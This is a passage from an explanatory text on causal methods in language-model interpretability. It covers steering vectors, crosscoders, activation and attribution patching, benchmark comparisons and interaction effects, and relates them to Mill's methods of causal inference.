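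More pairs can make the cluster smaller. "The hotel was superb" and "The hotel was average" might differ in A but not in G. If the label also changes, G can't be the cause in that pair. But some features in earlier layers will change whenever A does, and no natural pair can separate them from A. To separate them, the investigator has to alter A during a run, for instance by copying in its value from the run on the other sentence, as the next section describes.

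### The difference-in-means vector

Any one pair contains accidental differences, which tend to cancel out over many pairs. Researchers therefore record the activations at one layer for every input, average each side, and subtract:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

Here h⁺ stands for the activations on the n₊ positive inputs and h⁻ for those on the n₋ negative inputs. The result, v, is the *difference-in-means vector*. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example:

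| Topic | Positive review | Negative review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | (4, 5) | (1, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Toaster | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Hotel | (3, 3) | (1, 4) | (2, −1) |
| Mean | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | (3, 0) |

The second number rises in one pair and falls in another, so the changes cancel and v is (3, 0). To detect praise in a new review, the investigator scales v to length 1, giving (1, 0), and measures how far the review's activation extends in that direction. To steer the model, the investigator adds a multiple of v to the activation during a run. For instance, adding v once to the negative hotel review's activation changes it from (1, 4) to (4, 4).

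The vector is a useful extra candidate because it doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder having found the right feature. However, it mixes everything that tends to differ between the two sides. If positive reviews have more of A and less of G, v combines the two and cannot show which matters.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested difference-in-means vectors and other methods on 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept they had 72 texts that included it and 72 that didn't. The texts weren't minimal pairs, so the comparison was closer to Mill's joint method than to his method of difference.

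In the detection test, each method had to pick out new texts containing the concept. Some of the texts without it were made deliberately difficult by using a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. Another model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets zero on any of them, such as garbled text about the right concept, gets zero overall.

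| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference-in-means vector and the probe were equally good at detection, but the vector was more than twice as good at steering. Using the labelled texts to choose autoencoder features made detection much better and steering slightly worse. As with the probes in the previous section, detection scores predicted causal effects poorly. They may not even measure much about the model, since a program that only counted words in the text scored 0.914.

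A direction can be causally important and still get a low steering score, because adding the same vector at every token is a crude intervention. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) studied how a written instruction changes a model's activations. They gave the model the same answer twice, once after the original prompt and once after a prompt that also asked for some trait, such as flattery. Subtracting one set of activations from the other showed that the instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. They then trained a simple function to set the steering strength for each token. The best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

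Autoencoder features can also do better than AxBench suggested. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features in Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. These features steered the model about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored around 0.6 on this model in AxBench. Prompting worked better than either. The selection procedure included a check on each feature's effect on the output, but leaving it out made little difference, so here the features chosen by correlation mostly had the expected effects. The tags were simple, popular topics, which may have helped, since prompting also scored higher than in AxBench.

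### How reliable the vectors are

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-in-means vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others. Even a vector that works on average can have no effect on some questions, or shift the answer in the wrong direction.

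Braun found two measurements that predict whether steering will succeed, and an investigator can take both before steering. The first is how well the pairs agree, measured by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and v. In the example above, the similarities are high, at 0.95 for the film, 1 for the toaster and 0.89 for the hotel. The second is how well v separates the two sides. In the example, it separates them completely, because the positive reviews have values of 3 to 5 along v and the negative ones all have a value of 1. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

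Braun also made vectors for the same behaviour with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Several vectors can therefore steer the same behaviour, so a vector's success doesn't show that the model normally uses that exact direction.

Results also vary between models. In *Steering off Course* (ACL 2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. They did not test difference-in-means, but two of their methods are closely related to it and also insert a vector into the activations. To make a *task vector*, researchers give the model several worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, and save an activation. They then insert it into a run without examples to see whether the model can still do the task. To make a *function vector*, they instead average the outputs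 of selected attention heads over many such prompts.

In just 35% of the combinations of model and task, task vectors at the best layer reached at least 90% of the accuracy obtained with five worked examples. Function vectors reached that level in 20% of combinations with the default settings, and in 52% after a long search for better ones. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, about a tenth of the total, although the method assumes that a few heads are enough. The field of a causal claim should therefore name the model as well as the kind of input.

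### Unbalanced pairs

If the two sides differ consistently in something besides the concept, averaging will preserve that difference. In the two-number example, suppose the investigator has only the positive film review, (4, 5), and the negative toaster review, (1, 1). The vector is now (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. On this vector, the negative film review scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8, and the positive toaster review gets the same score, 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8, even though their sentiments are opposite.

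In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem for ten AxBench concepts. They used a variant of difference-in-means that compares each concept's average with the average across all the concepts. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic direction had caused the drop.

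That repair requires knowing each text's topic, which Xenos and colleagues' own method does not. Their method keeps only the directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do. With the skewed data, it scored 0.543. In their main tests on three models, it beat ordinary difference-in-means on AxBench by 75% to 151%, although prompting still did best.

Other imbalances come from careless wording. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an image generator in which a vector for age also changed people's gender, because the prompts had paired "young woman" with "old man".

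An imbalance can also come from the model's own answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discusses models that judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. When the right answer was "contradiction", nearly all the models' wrong answers were "entailment". Subtracting failures from successes therefore gives a vector for preferring one label, and adding it might improve the score without improving the reasoning. Similarly, if the investigator in our review example sorts reviews by the model's label, a vector from a late layer may represent only the word "positive" that the model is about to output.

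| What differs | Example | How to balance it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A long rave and a one-line complaint | Match the word counts, or make each side the longer one equally often |
| Topic | Praise for films and criticism of toasters | Write both versions for every topic |
| Tone | "Superb!" and "slightly disappointing" | Match the strength, for example "superb" with "dreadful" |
| Output label | Every success has one label and every failure the other | Include both labels on each side, or swap what the labels mean |

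Some of these problems are easy to detect. If length alone distinguishes the two sides, the pairs are unbalanced. The investigator can also compute a separate vector for a suspected confounder, such as topic, and check its cosine similarity to v. Braun's agreement measure won't reveal this kind of confounding, because if every pair compares a film with a toaster, all the differences will point in the same wrong direction. A better test is to score reviews that break the pattern, such as criticism of films and praise for toasters.

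### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An investigator can also keep the input the same and change the model. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, for instance to turn a "base" model, which continues text, into a chat assistant. If the two versions respond differently to the same input, the extra training caused the difference. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect the internal changes to be limited, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training. But Mill's obstacle remains, because fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once. The investigator still has to find out which of the resulting differences matter.

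The comparison needs one list of features for both models. Two separately trained autoencoders won't provide it, because their features differ even when they are trained on the same model. A *crosscoder* is a single dictionary trained on both models. It computes one list of feature values f₁, f₂, … for each input, and gives every feature two directions, one for each model:

base activation ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + … + constant

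chat activation ≈ f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + … + constant

If a feature's direction has length 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, the feature contributes only to the chat model's activations, and researchers call it "chat-only". Such a feature is a natural candidate for the cause of a behaviour that only the chat model shows.

Minder and colleagues found that many chat-only features were by-products of how the crosscoder was trained. The original design penalises the length of both directions, which can shrink a base direction to zero even when the base model still represents the concept weakly. The base model may also represent the concept through a different set of features. In Gemma 2 2B, the original design gave 3,176 chat-only features, most of which also helped explain the base model's activations. A newer design, which uses a version of TopK instead of the penalty, largely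 avoided the problem.

They then tested the candidates by taking the base model's activations at a middle layer, adding the chat directions of selected features, and running the rest of the chat model from there. They measured how much closer this brought the output probabilities to the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 features from the newer design by how specific to the chat model they seemed. Near the start of an answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the original design, the same ranking failed to identify the features that mattered.

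Adding all the newer crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. The dictionary therefore still leaves out much of the difference between the two models.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to fine-tuning that changes a model only slightly. They tested it on ten models with known quirks, such as repeating a false claim about baking or giving risky financial advice. For each, they took the three features that differed most between the original and fine-tuned models, and added or subtracted them in both. They found an effective feature for all ten models, compared with six for an earlier crosscoder. In the baking case, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted the claim when the feature was added.

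In most cases, only changing the top-ranked feature had a consistent effect, although the other two also differed between the models. Results were weaker for a model that had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. Adding its feature to the original model made the original talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

As a control, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every feature in the part of the dictionary reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a feature is equally strong in both models, and none had an effect when added or subtracted. A similar control for pairs of inputs is to split the positive reviews into two random halves and compute the difference-in-means vector between them. If this vector is about as long as the one between positive and negative reviews, or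 steers the model about as well, the original vector is probably noise.

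## Changing one component and rerunning the model

Two matched reviews never differ in only one feature, because an earlier difference in the network must have caused that feature to differ. An intervention avoids this problem by replacing one activation and leaving everything before it the same as in the original run. Any later difference must therefore come from the replacement.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which the usual problems of inferring causes from incomplete observation do not arise. Patients in a medical trial may take other drugs or change their diets, but nothing comparable happens to a network between two runs, and the investigator can read every number in both. The investigator still has to decide what to replace, what to replace it with and how to measure the result, and any of these choices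 can lead to a wrong answer.

### Removing a component

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

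To test whether an attention head contributes to this, an investigator can ablate it:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
2. Run it again, replacing the head's output with a fixed value.
3. See how far the logit difference falls.

The simplest fixed value is zero. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* for TransformerLens, a software library for such experiments, sets one first-layer attention head to zero while GPT-2 Small runs on a sentence about language processing. The model's average prediction error rises from 4.00 to 5.45. The head clearly matters for something, but this result doesn't show what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that even a short sentence carries many pieces of information, such as its language, its topic and the kind of answer it calls for. Ablating a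 component has an effect if the component matters for any of them.

Zero is also an arbitrary value. Suppose a head's output is 9 when the answer is "John" and 11 when it is "Mary". Later layers may depend on the output being around 10, so setting it to zero can disrupt much more than the choice of name. Replacing it with the average, 10, removes only the information about which name is the answer. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used averages instead.

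They averaged over sentences similar to the ones they were studying, but with three different names. In every sentence they were studying, one name appears twice, so an average over those sentences would keep the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

### Copying a value from another run

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a second input. The investigator chooses a "clean" sentence that produces the behaviour and a "corrupted" one that doesn't, and keeps them as similar as possible. In this example, both sentences begin "After John and Mary went to the store" and end "gave a bottle of milk to", and only the giver changes:

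| Sentence | Score for "Mary" minus score for "John" |
|---|---|
| Clean: John gives the milk | 2.74 |
| Corrupted: Mary gives the milk | −4.28 |

On the clean sentence, GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 4.5%, according to TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*.

The investigator saves the activations from the clean run, then runs the corrupted sentence with one activation replaced by its clean value. The *normalised score* measures how much of the behaviour this restores:

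score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose copying one head's output raises the logit difference from −4.28 to 1.00. The score is then (1.00 + 4.28) / (2.74 + 4.28), or 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. A negative score means it pushed the model further towards the wrong name.

A patch can get a high score just by damaging the model. If the model can no longer tell the names apart, the logit difference will be about zero, which gives a score of 0.61. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' logits separately. They still trust the logit difference more than other measures, partly because a patch's effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

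The two values in the table differ in size because GPT-2 Small favours "John", the more common name. TransformerLens cancels out this bias by using each pair in both directions. The averages over eight sentences are 3.55 for clean runs and −3.55 for corrupted ones.

Patching can also separate the three features that recordings of "I loved this film!" and "I hated this film!" left in one cluster: praise words (A), film as the topic (C) and complaints (G). Suppose that the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is 4 on the first review and −4 on the second. The investigator runs the second review and copies in one feature at a time from the first:

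| Feature | Change in value | Logit difference after the patch | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: praise words | 0 to 2.9 | −3 | 0.13 |
| C: film as the topic | 2.1 to 2.2 | −4 | 0 |
| G: complaints | 3.1 to 0 | 2 | 0.75 |

In this invented case, the model calls the first review positive mainly because it contains no complaints. To change a feature's value, the investigator multiplies the change by the feature's decoder direction and adds the result to the activation. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

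### Restoring and damaging

Patching can go in either direction. Copying clean values into a corrupted run, called *denoising*, tests what is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted values into a clean run, called *noising*, tests what the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not mirror images, and show why with two components, A and B:

| How A and B produce the behaviour | Restoring A in a corrupted run | Damaging A in a clean run |
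|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B still works |

These are the conjunctions and disjunctions of Mackie's analysis. An investigator who patches in only one direction will miss every cause of one kind. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these techniques to non-experts, says that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But the activation may instead hold half of what the model needs, as in the first row of the table.

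Heimersheim and Nanda also give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. The corrupted input is a pair of random words. Noising finds the whole circuit, because damaging the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. Restoring them one at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps. Restoring the whole last layer would restore any behaviour for the same reason, so doing that would not help locate the cause.

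"Necessary" and "sufficient" therefore have a narrower meaning here than in Mackie's analysis, where they apply to every case in the field. A patch tests one pair of inputs, and a restored component is sufficient only together with everything the two inputs share. Like Mill's method of difference, patching cannot identify the causes that the two cases share. For example, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" should both be followed by a country. Patching between them can find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that make the answer a country.

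The remedy is to use several corrupted inputs. In the sentence about the milk, changing the giver from John to Mary lets us trace information about which name is the answer and where that name appears. Changing the giver to Alice leaves no name repeated, so this contrast can reveal the components that detect repetition.

### Searching the whole network

An investigator who has no particular component in mind can patch each one in turn. TransformerLens starts with the *residual stream*, the running total at each token to which every layer adds its output. Patching it at every layer and token takes 180 patches for a model with 12 layers and a prompt of 15 tokens. In the early layers, only the patch at the giver's name affects the prediction. In layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

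A second sweep, over all 144 attention heads, finds a few early heads that seem to detect the repeated name, some middle heads that move this information, and some late heads that copy the remaining name to the output. The sweeps also pick out a block of neurons in the first layer. This block matters for almost any task in GPT-2 Small, probably because later layers read the input words through it. It is a cause of this behaviour, but it explains little about this behaviour in particular because almost every other task depends on it too.

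Sweeps find components but don't show how they connect. To trace the connections, Wang and colleagues developed *path patching*, which changes what one component passes to another while everything else receives the original value. They started from the output, found the heads that affect it directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, which in effect find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

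Every patch needs its own run, which becomes expensive in larger models. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so testing each one at every position of a 100-token text would take 120,000 runs. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all of these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the logit difference would change if an activation changed very slightly:

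estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For example, if a head's output is (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted one, the difference is (2, −1). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), restoring the head's clean output should raise the logit difference by about 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2), or 1.2.

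One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the network. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs, so for GPT-2 XL this method is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position.

The formula assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x), and patching would raise x from −1 to 3. The neuron's output would rise from 0 to 3. But a slight change in x at −1 doesn't affect the output, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0. Nanda found the linear approximation decent for small components such as single attention heads, but bad for the whole residual stream.

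Mistakes like this matter because attribution patching is mainly used to make a shortlist for real patching, which can rule out false candidates but won't test a cause that the shortlist left out. The *integrated gradients* method reduces the problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean values. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first quarter of that range and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying this by the change of 4 gives the correct answer, 3.

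Pruning algorithms start with the whole network and remove connections that aren't needed for the behaviour. The best known, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from the output. It replaces each connection's value with one from a corrupted run and permanently removes the connection if the output barely changes. The order of removal can affect the result, because if either of two connections is enough to produce the behaviour, the algorithm removes the first one it tries and then has to keep the second.

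*Mask* methods give each connection a number from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). They train all these numbers together to preserve the model's output while removing as many connections as possible, then convert each number to 0 or 1.

### Comparing the search methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to find out which methods work best. In the first part, which tests circuits, the researchers keep the connections that a method ranks highest, replace the others with values from a different input, and calculate how much of the original logit difference remains. A result of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. They repeat this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and report the average distance from 1, so lower is better.

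| Method | Names task, GPT-2 Small | Names task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Comparing recorded activations, without interventions | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
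| Mask training | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Surprisingly, real patching did much worse on Qwen than attribution patching, which approximates it. This may be because real patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Attribution patching has the same weakness, so the number of examples seems the likelier explanation. Estimating effects on many examples may therefore be a better guide than measuring them exactly on a few.

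The second part of the benchmark is about locating where a model represents a particular variable, and it uses a stricter test than whether a patch changes the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives a simple example. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks a certain activation holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, and copies in that activation from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Any other answer counts against the hypothesis, even if the patch changed the output.

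Mueller and colleagues applied this test to several kinds of unit. The table shows how often the output matched the prediction, averaged over the model's layers:

| Variable | Trained directions | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question (Gemma-2 2B) | 88% | 82% | 70% | 63% |
| Position of that answer in the list (Gemma-2 2B) | 76% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
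| A city's continent (Gemma-2 2B) | 75% | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| Carrying the one in addition (Llama-3.1 8B) | 52% | 52% | 41% | 35% |

Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons, and usually did worse. This weakens the case for using features as the list of candidate causes, since the main reason for training an autoencoder was to avoid the faults of neurons. However, "neurons" here means the individual numbers in an activation, and a program chose the group of them that worked best for each variable, so the result doesn't show that single neurons have clear meanings. The researchers also used existing public autoencoders, and better ones might narrow the gap.

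The trained directions came from *distributed alignment search*, which looks for directions that make this test succeed, so it is unsurprising that they did best. A later part of this section describes a risk of searching this way. None of the methods found convincing evidence of a variable for carrying the one. The models may not have such a variable, or may represent it in a form that these methods can't detect.

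### Behaviours that take a whole answer

Patching is simplest when one token settles whether the behaviour occurred. For something like writing in verse, an investigator could generate a full answer after every patch and have someone grade it, but this would be slow. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, found a way to avoid it:

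1. Ask the model "What is time?" once with an instruction to use prose and once with an instruction to use verse, and save both answers.
2. Run the prose prompt again, with one attention head's output copied from the verse prompt.
3. Calculate how probable the saved verse answer now is, compared with the saved prose answer.
4. Repeat for every head and rank them.

The measure in step 3 is log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer), which extends the logit difference from one token to a whole text. One weakness is that a head might get a low score if it made the model write a different poem.

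The researchers used 50 pairs of prompts for each of three behaviours: writing in verse, refusing requests and being less sycophantic. They then steered three models through the heads that each method ranked highest. Another model graded the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it got full marks for showing the behaviour, staying on topic and reading fluently.

| How the heads were chosen | Average success rate |
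|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Probes | 34% |
| Random choice | 27% |
| Setting each head to zero | 26% |

Patching beat probes on average, as expected if probes find information that the model doesn't use. But the advantage was modest, and probes sometimes did better. With one steering method, probes reached 45% for verse in Qwen-14B, compared with 20% for activation patching.

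Successful steering is also weak evidence that the chosen heads normally produce the behaviour. For sycophancy, steering a random 3% of the heads was enough for complete success. In some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering a selected few. On prompts from other datasets, success rates fell to 10–30% for sycophancy and 20–80% for verse.

### When the replacement causes the effect

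Ranking heads by setting them to zero did no better than choosing them at random, while patching the same heads gave a useful ranking. The components and models were the same, so the replacement value made the difference. It also affected scores on the benchmark, where attribution patching scored 0.03 on the names task in GPT-2 Small with values from another input, but 0.28 with averages. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the benchmark used values from another input to test the circuits.

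Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of making the corrupted run: swapping a name or landmark for a similar one, and keeping the words but adding large random numbers to their representations. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, adding random numbers produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16. Importance there was two to five times higher than with swapped words, which produced no obvious peak at that layer.

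The two methods also gave different results for attention heads in the names task. When results were measured by probability, swapping names identified three of the four heads that suppress the repeated name, and adding noise identified two. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although that head normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise largely stopped this behaviour, which is why the head seemed harmful.

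A network will compute an output from any numbers put into it, including numbers that no text would produce. The output is a real effect of those numbers, but we may learn little from it about how the network handles ordinary text. Mill saw this danger in experiments where the effect comes from the means of making the change.

Copying values from a real run makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The network can produce each value in a patched run, though the combination may be new. For example, if one head receives its value from the sentence where John gives and another keeps its value from the sentence where Mary gives, the network has evidence both that John is the repeated name and that Mary is, which no sentence in the dataset would give it.

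An investigator can check for this by repeating the experiment with several replacement values to see whether the result depends on one of them. They can also compare activations from the edited run, including those in later layers, with recorded ones to see whether the edit has put the network in a state it doesn't normally reach. Changing the activation in small steps shows whether the effect appears gradually or only once the value has left its normal range.

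### Patches that use an inactive path

Sometimes a patch has exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 how this can happen when an investigator patches a direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. They gave a small example in which a network receives a number x and outputs the same number. It has three internal units:

- The first unit equals x, but the output ignores it.
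- The second unit is always 0, but the output would count it twice.
- The third unit equals x, and the output counts it once.

If x is 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. If x is 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3. In both cases, x reaches the output only through the third unit.

Suppose an investigator patches the direction that points equally along the first two units. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 3 in the second, so copying the second run's value into the first adds 2 to the sum. Each of the two units rises by 1, and the units become (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if x had been 3.

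The network doesn't use this direction, even though it represents x perfectly by the benchmark's strict test. The first unit tracks x without affecting the output. The second could affect the output but stays constant until the patch uses the variation in the first to switch it on. Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in real language models, in both the names task and factual recall. Methods such as distributed alignment search are especially prone to it because they look for any direction that changes the output in the right way.

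Makelov and colleagues proposed removing the part of the direction that can't affect the rest of the network, then patching again. In the example, this removes the first unit and leaves the second, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch has no effect. They did not reject the technique altogether, and described a direction in the names task that held up.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and other researchers behind distributed alignment search argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find reasonable. They attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but agreed that the examples had been useful to the field.

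The reply doesn't change the arithmetic of the small example. A direction can pass a patching test even if the network never uses it, so passing isn't enough to show that the network uses the direction. The dispute is over how often this happens in practice and how to recognise it. In the small example, recorded activations would reveal the problem immediately, because the second unit is never 1 in a normal run. The problem may be harder to detect in a real network, because an almost inactive path can still vary a little.

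### Which of Mill's requirements an intervention meets

If a circumstance is a single number in the network, intervening on that number meets the requirement of Mill's method of difference exactly, which no pair of natural inputs can do. The investigator can also produce a suspected cause and see what follows, which Mill thought observation could never replace. In these respects, it is accurate to describe networks as closed and controlled.

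Changing only one circumstance is harder when the circumstances are concepts. An attention head's output can carry both the name of the person who receives the milk and that name's position in the sentence, so copying the output may change two circumstances at once. To separate them, the investigator needs more pairs of inputs, such as sentences in which the name changes but its position doesn't.

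Mill also valued experiments because they take place in known surroundings. An investigator who patches a component knows its surroundings only in the sense that they can read every number in the network. Whether the network is in a normal state depends on the replacement value.

Interventions are still subject to Mill's limit on working backwards from an effect to its cause. A sweep comes close to overcoming this limit by testing every component on a list, but it can't test components left off the list. A single patch shows only what a component did on one pair of inputs. Establishing a general law requires many varied pairs, just as the method of agreement requires many varied cases.

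The network is "closed" in the sense that nothing outside it interferes with the experiment, but changing one part can still affect the rest. Every later component receives the edited value and responds to it, and some can make up for a part that the investigator removed.

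## Backup, combined and cancelling causes

An intervention that changes only one feature, and nothing before it, can still miss a cause, because the effect of removing a feature depends on what the other features are doing. Mill called the underlying problem the *intermixture of effects*, in which several causes act on one effect and their separate shares are hard to tell apart. He thought his methods of observation and experiment were mostly "quite unequal to cope" with it, and that only deduction from the laws of the separate causes could handle it.

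Mill described two ways that causes can combine. Their effects can add up, as when two forces push the same object. They can also produce something together that neither produces alone, which he compared to chemistry. Nobody could have predicted water by studying hydrogen and oxygen separately, so "we require a specific experiment on the two combined".

Mill thought the additive form was much harder to investigate, because the separate effects merge into a total. Even if mercury helps to cure a disease, many other things do too, and some patients will recover without it while others take it and die. Comparing a patient before and after the dose doesn't help, because other causes have also acted in the meantime.

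In a neural network, the order of difficulty is reversed. Nothing else acts on the network between two runs, so if effects add up, removing one feature shows exactly what it contributed. The chemical form, in which they don't, is harder because it requires testing combinations of features, and there are a great many of them.

### Two features and four runs

Suppose our invented review-labelling model calls a review "positive" if it contains praise words (A) or a recommendation (R). One review has both. The investigator runs it four times, removing neither feature, one of them, or both. (All figures for this model are made up.)

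| Praise words (A) | Recommendation (R) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 4 |
| removed | present | 4 |
| present | removed | 4 |
| removed | removed | 0 |

Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the effect. An investigator who stopped after the first three runs, before removing both, would rule out each feature as a cause.

Now suppose that the model needs both praise words and film as the topic (C):

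| Praise words (A) | Film as the topic (C) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 4 |
| removed | present | 0 |
| present | removed | 0 |
| removed | removed | 0 |

In this case, removing either feature removes the behaviour entirely, so each seems to be responsible for 100% of it. Both figures are correct, but they can add up to 200% because they are not shares of the behaviour. The two tables correspond to the disjunctive and conjunctive causes in Mackie's analysis.

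The fourth run makes it possible to calculate an *interaction*, which measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate ones:

interaction = (both present) − (only the first) − (only the second) + (neither)

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) uses an averaged version of this formula to study which parts of a robot's input work together. The first table gives 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, which indicates redundancy. The second gives 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +4, which indicates that the features complement each other. An interaction of zero means the features' combined effect is the sum of their separate effects.

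Causes can also cancel each other out. Suppose praise words raise the logit difference by 3 and complaints (G) lower it by 3. The review "Superb sound, but it broke within a week" then scores 0, the same as a review with neither feature. We can detect both causes by removing one at a time, since the score falls to −3 without the praise and rises to +3 without the complaint. Removing both at once leaves the score at 0, so that test would miss them.

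Mill's example of cancelling causes is an object held still by two equal and opposite forces. He concluded that laws of causation should describe what a cause *tends* to do. For example, an upward pull of one ton won't lift a three-ton weight, but the weight will press on a scale with one ton less force.

Cancellation is harder to detect when the suppressing component reacts to the promoting one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes an early component that adds x to a token's score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. An investigator would underestimate the early component's direct effect by 70%.

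### Redundant causes and broken chains

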